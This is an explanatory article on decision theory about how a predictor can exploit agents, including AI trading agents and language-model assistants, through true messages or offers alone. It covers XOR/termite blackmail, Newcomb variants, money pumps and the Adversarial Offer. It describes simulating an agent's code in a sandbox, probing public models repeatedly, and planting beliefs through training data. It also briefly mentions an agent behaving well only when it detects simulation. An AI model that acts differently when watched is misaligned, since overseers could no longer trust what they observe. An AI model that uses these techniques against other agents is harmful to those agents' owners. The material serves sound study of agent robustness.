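# Exploiting predictable AI agents through messages and offers alone

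## What does it mean to exploit an agent by prediction alone?

Exploitation by prediction means predicting how an agent will respond to a message or an offer, and choosing what to send so as to profit from the response. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, a trading program, an assistant built on a language model, or an idealised decision-maker that philosophers define by a single rule. The predictor is the party making the prediction, and the target is the agent whose responses it predicts. The subject draws on decision theory, which studies how one agent should choose, and on game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on each other's choices. It also matters for computer security, because anyone who uses a program to answer messages has to expect some from people who have studied how it responds.

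In the cases that follow, the adversary can only choose what to say or offer, and any loss comes from how the target reacts. Most exploitation relies on a power to hurt, as robbery does, but this adversary cannot damage the target directly. It may also hold nothing the target needs, and it may tell the truth throughout.

### A test for information-only leverage

Information-only leverage is an adversary's power to profit from a target agent by choosing which messages or offers to send, when the target could ignore them all and be no worse off than if they had never come. The test is whether the target would be as well off ignoring the message it actually received, or declining the offer, as it would have been if the adversary had never made contact. If so, any loss results from the target's own choice. The target's outside option is what it is sure to keep by ignoring or refusing.

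A fair sale also passes this test, since the buyer could have walked away, so we also have to consider the target's outcome. The target is clearly exploited if it ends up worse off than it would have been with its outside option, because it would have done better to hear nothing. If it ends up better off than that, but with a smaller share than a less predictable agent would have got, it has only bargained badly.

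The exploit itself runs in three steps:

1. The predictor learns the target's response rule, meaning what the target would do on receiving each of the messages it might receive.
2. It looks for a message or offer to which that rule gives a bad response, one that costs the target something and pays the predictor.
3. It sends the message only where it expects the message to pay, and otherwise keeps quiet.

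The last step saves effort, but it also changes what the message means. A selective predictor sends a message partly because of what its reader would do with it, whereas a weather report goes out regardless of what its readers are like.

The Counterfactual Blackmail thought experiment in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) has all three steps but still fails the test. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known to be honest and very good at predicting AI systems, obtains its source code. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and only a $100 million payment from the agent in that time will stop it. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent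 will pay. An agent that weighs its options after the release does pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and so releases the virus.

The agent cannot ignore the demand without harm, because it would lose $150 million that it would have kept if the researcher had stayed away. The virus causes this loss, and the message only contains the price of stopping the virus.

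The researcher would never have released the virus against an agent sure to refuse, so in one sense refusing does the agent no harm here either. The test deliberately excludes this consideration by starting from the message the agent has received and holding fixed everything the adversary has already done. Otherwise nearly any threat would count as harmless, because a good enough forecaster leaves stubborn agents alone. The letter in LessWrong's *termite dilemma* does pass the test, because its sender did not cause the infestation it describes, and throwing the letter away leaves the building exactly as it was.

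### Why software is easier to predict than people

A predictor needs some representation of its target. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a mental model, a set of notes and a computer simulation as examples. They compare an agent and a good model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but both give 7,336 for 6,288 plus 1,048, so anyone who has seen one answer can be fairly sure of the other.

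Someone predicting a person mostly has to rely on mental models and notes, but software can be simulated. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) points out that if an AI agent's source code is available, another party can run it in a sandbox and learn what it will do in the real encounter. The paper assumes that the AI either does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge. This assumption is important because an agent that could detect a simulation might behave well only when simulated.

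All of this can work without leaked code, since some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and two parties to a negotiation may be paying for the same commercial model. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) mentions running an instance of an opponent's AI as one of a player's options. A seller cannot copy a human customer and try the sales talk on the copy first.

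Even without a copy of the agent, a predictor can test how it responds. It can make the same offer to a public model a hundred times, in a fresh conversation each time, and the model can't notice the repetition unless its operator has given it a memory. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the predictor learns how often the model gives each answer, and a hundred trials estimate each frequency with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The method's weakness is that a deployed agent often has private instructions and a history that the predictor's test version lacks.

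The forecast generally doesn't have to be close to perfect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether their own system will cooperate with them already raise the problems that philosophers illustrate with infallible predictors. The required accuracy also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a wrong forecast costs the researcher $150 million and a right one brings in $100 million, so even a risk-neutral researcher would need to be more than 60% sure. An adversary that only sends messages loses almost nothing when the target ignores one, except perhaps some reputation, so it can still come out ahead when most of its forecasts are wrong.

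### Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

Whether the predictor profits depends on the target's response rule. Philosophers usually introduce such rules through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the agent's choice and left. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

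Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that one would most like to learn one had chosen. An agent that learns it took only the opaque box has a 99% chance of $1 million, for an expected payoff of $990,000. An agent that learns it took both boxes has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an expected payoff of only $11,000, so an EDT agent takes just the opaque box.

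Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The choice cannot change whether the million is in the opaque box. If the probability that it is there is *p*, taking only the opaque box yields *p* times $1 million on average, and taking both yields $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor has usually predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

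The whole difference fits into one term of a formula, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show. Let *K* stand for the background facts that an act *A* cannot influence, and let V(*K*, *A*) be the payoff to expect from *A* when those facts hold. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

EDT: value of *A* = Σ Pr(*K* | *A*) · V(*K*, *A*)

CDT: value of *A* = Σ Pr(*K*) · V(*K*, *A*)

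The sums run over all possible *K*. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the background.

Philosophers still disagree about which agent chooses rightly. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice, not to the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. The dispute matters less for the study of exploitation. Newcomb's predictor gives money away and exploits nobody, but both agents are easy to predict, and a predictor with something to gain could use either prediction against the agent.

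An agent that uses policy selection chooses a rule in advance for how to respond to each possible message or observation, instead of judging each act after the message arrives. This changes the outcome in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. EDT and CDT agents would both take everything if they saw two full boxes, because the million is visibly there, so the predictor rarely fills the second box for them. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full and take it if the other is empty gets $990,010 on average, while one that always takes both gets $11,000.

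Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to Counterfactual Blackmail. An agent comparing "always pay" with "never pay" sees that the researcher would not release the virus against an agent that never pays, so it adopts that rule and sticks to it. A CDT agent agrees beforehand that it would be good to be such an agent, and would even pay to bind itself, but it hands over the $100 million once the virus is out.

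In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player whose strategy is fixed and known before the other player, the follower, chooses its best reply. An agent whose code others can read may become a leader without anyone intending it. This can help the agent. In some of the simulation games that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, a player that is open to inspection gains trust it could not otherwise get. But being readable hurts the agent when its strategy does badly against the follower's best reply.

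### Why free information is usually safe

It may still seem odd that merely receiving a message could leave anyone worse off. A theorem rules this out for a single decision-maker with no opponent. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, though Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sums up the advice as "look before you leap if looking is free", where "free" means that looking takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities.

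In their example, an agent can bet $1 on a horse at even odds or stay out, and may first listen to a tip. Suppose the horse has a 50% chance of winning, the tipster is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a favourable tip and 30% after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, the agent's best expected gain is zero. With it, the agent bets only after favourable tips, which come half the time, and gains an average of 40 cents per bet, so the tip is worth 20 cents. If the tipster knew nothing, the agent would ignore the tip and its best expected gain would again be zero.

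The general proof has the same shape. Let P(*k*) be the probability of receiving message *k*, and EU(*a* | *k*) the expected payoff of act *a* once *k* has come. Then

max over *a* of Σ P(*k*) · EU(*a* | *k*) ≤ Σ P(*k*) · [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *k*)]

The agent commits to the same act for all messages on the left side, while on the right it picks the best act for each message. The right side cannot be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act every time.

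London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the main assumptions behind this result. The agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The agent must later follow the plans it makes now, and its probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. The proof also assumes that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned, and Ahmed and Salow construct a counterexample by dropping only that assumption. In their example, a clock has 60 unmarked positions, and an agent glancing at it can locate the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, the agent can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. The agent therefore considers "even" two-thirds likely when the position is odd, and "odd" two-thirds likely when it is even.

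Now suppose someone sells bets on odd and on even for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays $1. Before looking, the agent values each bet at 50 cents and refuses both. After looking, it buys the one that is certain to lose. A seller who understands this has information-only leverage, because the seller only shows the agent a clock and names a price, and the agent could have turned down both bets. The case requires that the agent can't tell exactly which evidence the glance gave it, since otherwise it could work out where the hand is. Whether perception works this way is disputed, and how seriously to take the case depends on the answer.

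### How prediction undoes the guarantee

In the more familiar cases, knowing more hurts an agent because other players act differently. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) includes the case of two firms selling the same good. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same moment, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other watches, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to make 3 units and earn 9, which is less than it earned when it knew less.

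Mattsson and colleagues construct a similar case with an AI adviser that wants only to help. A defender who knows nothing declines to guess the state of the world and gets a payoff of 3. When the defender has an adviser who knows the state, the attacker expects a well-informed opponent and switches to another move. The defender then guesses correctly but gets only 2. Keeping the adviser secret would have prevented this loss. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) reports a 1991 result of Neyman's that information cannot hurt a player when the others do not know that the player has it.

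These losses are not examples of information-only leverage, because in both cases someone else has made a move that hurts the player, and ignoring the information does not undo that move. If the follower ignored what it saw and made its usual 4 units, it would earn 8, because the leader's extra output has already pushed the price down. If the defender ignored the adviser and declined to guess, its payoff would be 1.

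Good's theorem can also fail to apply when a predictor chooses the message. Economists who study persuasion describe a sender by a rule φ(*s* | *θ*), the probability of sending signal *s* when the state of the world is *θ*. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes the standard model, in which the sender commits to this rule before the state is settled, then observes the state and draws a signal, and the receiver updates its beliefs and acts. The sender may well have designed the rule with the receiver's likely reactions in mind, but once the rule is fixed, the signal depends only on the state. Good's theorem therefore applies, and a receiver that knows the rule cannot expect to do worse than with no signal, however selfish the sender is.

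A predictor can choose its messages by a rule of the form φ(*s* | *θ*, *r*), where *r* is the response it forecasts from this particular receiver. The weights P(*k*) in Good's inequality then depend on the receiver's own way of responding. The receiver's response to *s* also becomes evidence about *θ*, because the forecast helped determine in which states *s* would arrive. An EDT agent treats that evidence as a reason for acting, so a sender can make a harmful response look like evidence that *θ* is favorable. A CDT agent avoids this particular trap because it ignores such evidence when choosing how to act.

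The smallest example of making money this way is a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb. The boxes are the same as in the original problem, but the experimenters announce that they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that once it has seen the contents, it will take both boxes, whether the million is there or not. The predictor will have foreseen that, so the opaque box will very probably be empty. If the agent stays ignorant, it will take only the opaque box and very probably find the million, so it pays the dollar. Seeing the contents could hurt the agent only because of how it would respond. An agent that disregarded the announcement and took only the opaque box, whatever it saw, would have lost nothing by looking.

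CDT agents do not always want free information either. In a puzzle from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has no bearing on the boxes. But a reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box if she did not, and left the other box empty. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it does not look, it will take the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth an expected 50 cents at the initial odds. So a CDT agent prefers not to look. When the predictor is right, agents that look get $1 and agents that don't look get $2.

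## How can a true letter extract money from an agent its sender cannot harm?

An EDT agent in Optional Newcomb pays a dollar to stay ignorant. In *Exploiting EDT* (2014), Benya Fallenstein showed how to charge such an agent $100 million for good news that the payment does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein later named the case Evidential Blackmail.

As in Counterfactual Blackmail, an honest researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading agent, and here the researcher's predictions are perfect. The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million. The researcher has found out whether there is a scandal but played no part in it.

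The researcher could simply sell this information, but the risk is so small that the agent would not pay much to know. Instead, the researcher drafts a message asking for $100 million and sends it in only two situations:

- there is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse.

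In the message, the researcher explains this rule and says that one of the two situations holds, but not which. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. The researcher has foreseen this, so he or she sends the message whenever there is no scandal.

An agent of this kind loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases. In the other 0.4%, no message comes and it loses $150 million to the scandal, for an average loss of $100.2 million across all cases. An agent that would refuse loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of $0.6 million. Both agents face the same risk of a scandal, and the $99.6 million difference goes to the researcher.

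### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the case with a smaller demand. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay.

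They call this XOR Blackmail, after the "exclusive or" of logic, which holds when exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky himself objects that this is not what people normally mean by "blackmail", since the sender makes no threat.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) is an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent. Soares distinguishes four possibilities, according to whether the house has termites and whether the letter comes. The homeowner's policy for responding to the letter determines which two can occur. The results below assume a 1% chance of termites.

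| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites (99%) | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Her rule for responding to letters doesn't affect the chance of termites, only which houses get a letter. If her rule is to pay, she gets letters only when her house is sound, and she loses $990 on average, which is $1,000 times the chance of having no termites.

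Paying doesn't even give the agent more information. An agent who refuses to pay gets a letter only when she has termites, so the letter is a free and accurate warning. An agent who pays and knows about the scheme can learn just as much from the absence of a letter, so both could call an exterminator in exactly the same cases.

The letters to refusers earn the sender nothing directly, but they may be worth sending because they build its reputation. If the sender wrote only to payers with houses without termites, nobody would have seen a homeowner refuse and turn out to have termites, and homeowners would have less reason to believe the two are linked.

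Fallenstein originally called the scheme a "money pump" but dropped the term after a discussion under the post. The term usually means taking an agent round a loop of preferences as many times as one likes, whereas a single letter can extract at most the loss it is about. An agent that has just paid also has little left to fear from the same termites, so the sender needs a new uncertainty for the next letter. It could be about next year's termites or another company's chief executive.

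### How accurate the sender has to be

Soares's correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors often contradict themselves. Someone holding the letter seems able to choose whether she has termites, because she cannot both have termites and pay. Soares replied that paying has no effect on the termites and only wastes $1,000. He added that impossible branches are ordinary, since any deterministic program that compares several options will take only one of them. He also said in the MIRI exchange that the problem works just as well with a predictor that is 99% accurate, and probably even with one that is 51% accurate if the damage is large enough compared with the payment.

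Yudkowsky and Soares call the fallible version a trivial exercise and leave it to the reader. The calculation below is one way to do it. Let *p* be the chance of termites before any letter comes. Let *a* be the chance that the prediction matches what the agent does, and assume that it is the same for payers and refusers and does not depend on the termites. The sender now has to write about its prediction instead of the agent's future act, or some of its letters would be false. Bayes' rule then gives

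Pr(termites | letter, pay) = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Pr(termites | letter, refuse) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

An EDT agent pays if the probability of termites is higher given refusal than given payment by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. Suppose *p* is 1%. If the predictions are no better than coin flips, both probabilities are 1% and the agent keeps its money. With an accuracy of only 51.3%, the chance of termites is about 0.95% if the agent pays and 1.05% if it refuses. The gap is just over 0.001, so the agent pays, and the sender collects an average of about $513 from each such target.

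The accuracy the sender needs depends heavily on how likely the damage is. If one house in a thousand has termites, the sender needs an accuracy of about 62%, and if one in ten thousand does, about 91%. The original scandal case requires much higher accuracy because the researcher asks for two-thirds of a loss that is very unlikely. By the same formulas, an EDT agent pays the $100 million only if the researcher is right at least 99.8% of the time. At 99%, it would refuse that demand but would still pay up to about $42.7 million.

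### Why one agent pays and the other refuses

A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying does not remove termites and leaves it $1,000 worse off however likely termites are. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about whether the house has termites. With a perfect predictor, it expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays.

The correlation behind this comparison is real, but the sender created it by choosing who gets a letter. Imagine 10,000 homeowners who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, with termites in 1% of the houses in each group. Letters go to 9,900 payers, who lose $1,000 each, and to 100 refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each. Both groups have 100 houses with termites, so the payments leave the payers $9.9 million poorer as a group. An EDT agent that holds a letter in effect looks only at the people with letters, among whom paying appears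 far better than refusing.

An agent following functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also refuses to pay, because its response affects the circumstances in which the letter comes but not whether there are termites.

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that its followers choose acts for what they would reveal as well as for what they would cause. His example was Newcomb's problem, which was not ideal because the agents he accused of irrationality get the million. Isaacs and Levinstein add that other theories, including functional decision theory, also favour taking one box, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. The termite letter is better evidence for Lewis's charge. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) offers new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT, and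 the letter is its counterexample to EDT.

A claim about the agent itself can do similar damage even if it sounds false, because the agent's response can make it true. In the Cosmic Ray Problem of Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and reverse its choice, in which case it will need a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose the agent learns that it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it. An EDT agent then expects to lose $900 overall by taking the $100, so it takes the $1, which makes the claim true. A CDT agent takes the $100 without being hit, so the claim is false for it.

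Nobody profits in that story, but whoever owned the $100 would have a motive to make the claim. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that an adversary could also plant such beliefs through training data. If an EDT agent came to believe that agents like itself do well whenever they make a certain bad choice, it would make that choice.

### Self-knowledge and second thoughts

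The best-known defence of EDT, by the philosopher Ellery Eells, works well on an older counterexample called the Smoking Lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking. The lesion also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. A simple EDT agent does not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

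Eells replied that a self-aware agent would first notice its own desire to smoke, which philosophers came to call the "tickle". Once the agent has taken that desire into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so the agent may as well smoke. Fallenstein had long been uncomfortable with the Smoking Lesion as an argument against EDT for much the same reason, since an AI system would know its own goals.

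According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the tickle defence doesn't help against the termite letter. The sender's rule, not a hidden desire, links refusing to pay with having termites, so even an agent that knows itself perfectly will find that, given the letter, refusing would mean it has termites.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed another repair, called ratification, in which the agent supposes that it has already decided on an act and then checks whether the act still looks best. Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying passes this check, because even an agent that knows it is going to pay still takes refusal as a sign of termites. In their view, the agent avoids paying only if it is so certain it will refuse that it can't even consider paying. But then somebody must already have worked out that refusing is right and persuaded the agent that it will refuse.

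MIRI's *New paper*, the 2017 announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also states that the modifications that let an EDT agent smoke do not stop it from paying here. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* makes the same claim, but only for cases where the bad choice and the good outcome correlate perfectly.

That restriction leaves EDT's defenders a reply in cases where the sender can predict what the agent *intends* to do, but the agent might still slip between intending and acting. An agent that knows it intends to pay can infer that the sender predicted payment, and therefore that it has no termites. Refusing at the last moment would save $1,000 at almost no risk, so paying fails Jeffrey's check. An agent that intends to refuse can infer that it has termites, and a last-minute payment would not get rid of them, so refusing passes. The tickle defence also succeeds,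 because the agent's intention already reveals the prediction and the act adds no further evidence.

In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski tried out a version of this argument and found it implausible. He thought an agent that imagines refusing would quite likely also imagine that the researcher had foreseen the refusal. He then described a design for which the defence clearly fails. Some theoretical agents follow a "chicken rule": if they can prove what they are about to do, they do something else. Such an agent can't know in advance that it will pay, so it can't infer what the researcher predicted, but it does know that the prediction is correct, and it pays.

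The disagreement is about what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines refusing. If the prediction always matches the final act, a different act implies a different prediction, and an EDT agent pays. If the agent can learn the prediction by introspection, it refuses, as a CDT agent would. The 51.3% figure rests on the assumption that the agent does not have this knowledge.

Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that some forms of deliberation let an agent break these correlations by examining its own beliefs and desires, though he calls his proposal modest. His setting is Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent that reasoned this way would take both boxes. A good predictor would therefore leave the opaque box empty, and the agent would get only the smaller prize.

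### What can be said for the agent that pays

Demski pointed out that an EDT agent that hears about the scheme early enough would send the researcher's e-mails to spam and block the researcher's calls. Before any message arrives, how the agent would respond is unrelated to whether there is a scandal or an infestation, so it expects that being disposed to pay would only lose it money. With a 1% risk of termites, the agent would pay up to $990 for a reliable filter, and in the scandal case up to $99.6 million.

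Fallenstein accepted this and compared the agent to a CDT agent about to face Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor made its forecast, the CDT agent would pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box. Both agents can foresee that they will later choose badly by their present standards.

So the agent is vulnerable because it takes account of the letter before choosing how to respond. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant names XOR Blackmail as a case where CDT differs from "updateful" EDT, which conditions on what it has observed. An EDT agent can escape if it has enough warning and some way to bind itself, but an adversary will presumably try not to give it any warning.

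Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in such a situation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes a challenge for critics of evidential theories to describe a case like Newcomb's problem in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. The paper responds by analysing how a predictor could become reasonably accurate in realistic scenarios. It concludes that people could plausibly face such a decision, but holds that they should then take both boxes.

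The same challenge applies to the termite letter. To justify paying, an agent must believe that the sender would have predicted a refusal. A perfect record with agents that pay is no evidence of this, because a sender that predicted payment from everybody would have the same record. Such a sender would send letters only to sound houses, so the agent could safely refuse to pay. The agent therefore needs to know how accurately the sender predicted agents that refused, or how it makes its predictions. If the sender were known to run an exact copy of the agent's code, the agent would have much better grounds for paying than if the sender only had a long record of correct predictions about agents that paid.

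Critics of EDT also have to show that the case is fair, because anyone can invent a problem that punishes the followers of a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. The termite letter seems to meet this standard, since the sender cares only whether the agent would pay.

However, comparing how rich different agents end up is less conclusive than it looks. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions.

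This undermines the most tempting argument for paying, that payers who get a letter are far better off than refusers who get one. Those refusers are worse off because they have termites. But the average losses in the table can be criticized in a similar way, since payers and refusers get their letters in different circumstances.

A CDT agent doesn't need such a comparison, because paying costs $1,000 whether or not there are termites. Someone who favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem can't use that argument, since it would equally support taking both boxes. They can argue instead that an agent able to bind itself before the predictor went to work would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and to refusing to pay when it receives the termite letter. On this view, EDT is right to take one box but wrong to pay.

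### Paying for a less informative signal

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer their own case, which doesn't need an exotic predictor. Captors privately toss a fair coin. They will release their prisoner, John, unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before John learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. After heads, it flashes green 90% of the time and red 10% of the time, and after tails the proportions are reversed.

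Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device to flash red in any later round. The captors erase his memory after each round, so he can't tell which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance that he will be tortured is 90%. If he is someone who pays, the chance depends on the first round. If the light was red then, the chance is still 90%, because the second flash was bound to be red and adds no evidence. If it was green first and red second, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. So unless John is sure that this is the first round, paying puts his estimate between 50% and 90%. If he weights every red flash he might be seeing by its probability, the estimate is about 87%.

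An EDT agent that cares enough about torture therefore pays, even though the coin has already landed. The captors have almost complete power over John, but their offer doesn't use it, and refusing would make nothing worse. John's dollar gets him only a less reliable signal. In Optional Newcomb, the agent at least pays to prevent a later choice it expects to regret, but none of John's later choices depend on what he learns.

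Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that a ratification requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust such requirements, which sometimes rule out every available act. Their argument also depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers hold that John learns from a red flash only that he sees red at least once, and on that view paying does not improve his outlook.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed disputes the ostrich comparison in Lewis's complaint. He thinks it fits only a theory that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT does not recommend the pill, since taking it would not be evidence that things are going well.

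## How can a seller profit from a buyer who may refuse every offer?

An adversary with no information to sell can still exploit some agents by making offers. The simplest such exploit is the money pump, which works on agents with cyclic preferences. Such an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it pays a little for each swap until it has its original item back and less money.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the first published example, from 1955. A job candidate compares three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, but he prefers B to C and A to B because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. He starts with A, and the dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The candidate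 then has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

A candidate who knows in advance which swaps are coming can stop the pump. He foresees that if he gave up C for B, he would then pay for the last swap too and end up back at A, $60 poorer. He therefore pays $20 for C, which he prefers to A, and refuses the remaining swaps.

Gustafsson describes another version that works even on agents with foresight. Using the same contracts, the dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep A and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B, and if the candidate refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, which he would accept. Turning down B therefore means ending up with C, so he would take B. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore means ending up with B, and he would rather have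 A and be $20 poorer. So he pays $20 to keep a contract he already holds, though he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. He requires that the agent know the whole scheme beforehand, because even a rational agent could lose to someone better informed.

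The version of this argument for beliefs is called a Dutch book, a set of bets or choices that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely. He would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

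EDT and CDT agents both maximise expected utility, so the dean can't do this to either of them. But a seller who can predict a CDT agent can make money from it in another way.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer cares only about his average winnings and has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

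| The seller predicted that he would | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| buy box 1 | empty | $3 |
| buy box 2 | $3 | empty |
| buy neither | $3 | $3 |

A CDT buyer reasons that nothing he does now can change what is in the boxes. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities he gives to the seller having predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Then:

1. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, which has probability *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 the probability is *p*₀ + *p*₁.
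2. These two probabilities add up to 2*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂. Since *p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1, the sum is 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1.
3. At least one box therefore has a 50% chance or better of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50 on average.
4. That box costs $1, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents, and he buys it.

Buying a box looks worthwhile to him whatever he believes about her prediction. If he is 70% sure that she predicted box 1 and thinks box 2 was her only other possible prediction, he values box 2 at $2.10. If he thinks she expected him to buy nothing, he believes both boxes are full, and buying looks even better.

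But the seller is right three times out of four, so the box the buyer picks contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It is worth 75 cents on average, and he pays $1 for it, so he loses an average of 25 cents. From 100 such buyers, the seller collects $100 and pays out about $75.

In *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a forum exchange about the paper, a reader objected that a CDT buyer would work out the 75 cents and keep his dollar. Oesterheld replied that an EDT buyer uses that figure, the expected content of a box *given that he buys it*, and therefore declines. A CDT buyer estimates the contents without treating his own choice as evidence, since buying the box doesn't change what is in it. He knows beforehand that he will regret the purchase, because once he has paid, he too will conclude that the box is probably empty.

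The offer counts as information-only leverage because the seller has put nothing harmful in the boxes and a buyer who walks away keeps everything he had. This makes the case stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent gets less than an EDT agent but still leaves with $1,000. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the chance to make money also gives other people a reason to put CDT agents in this situation.

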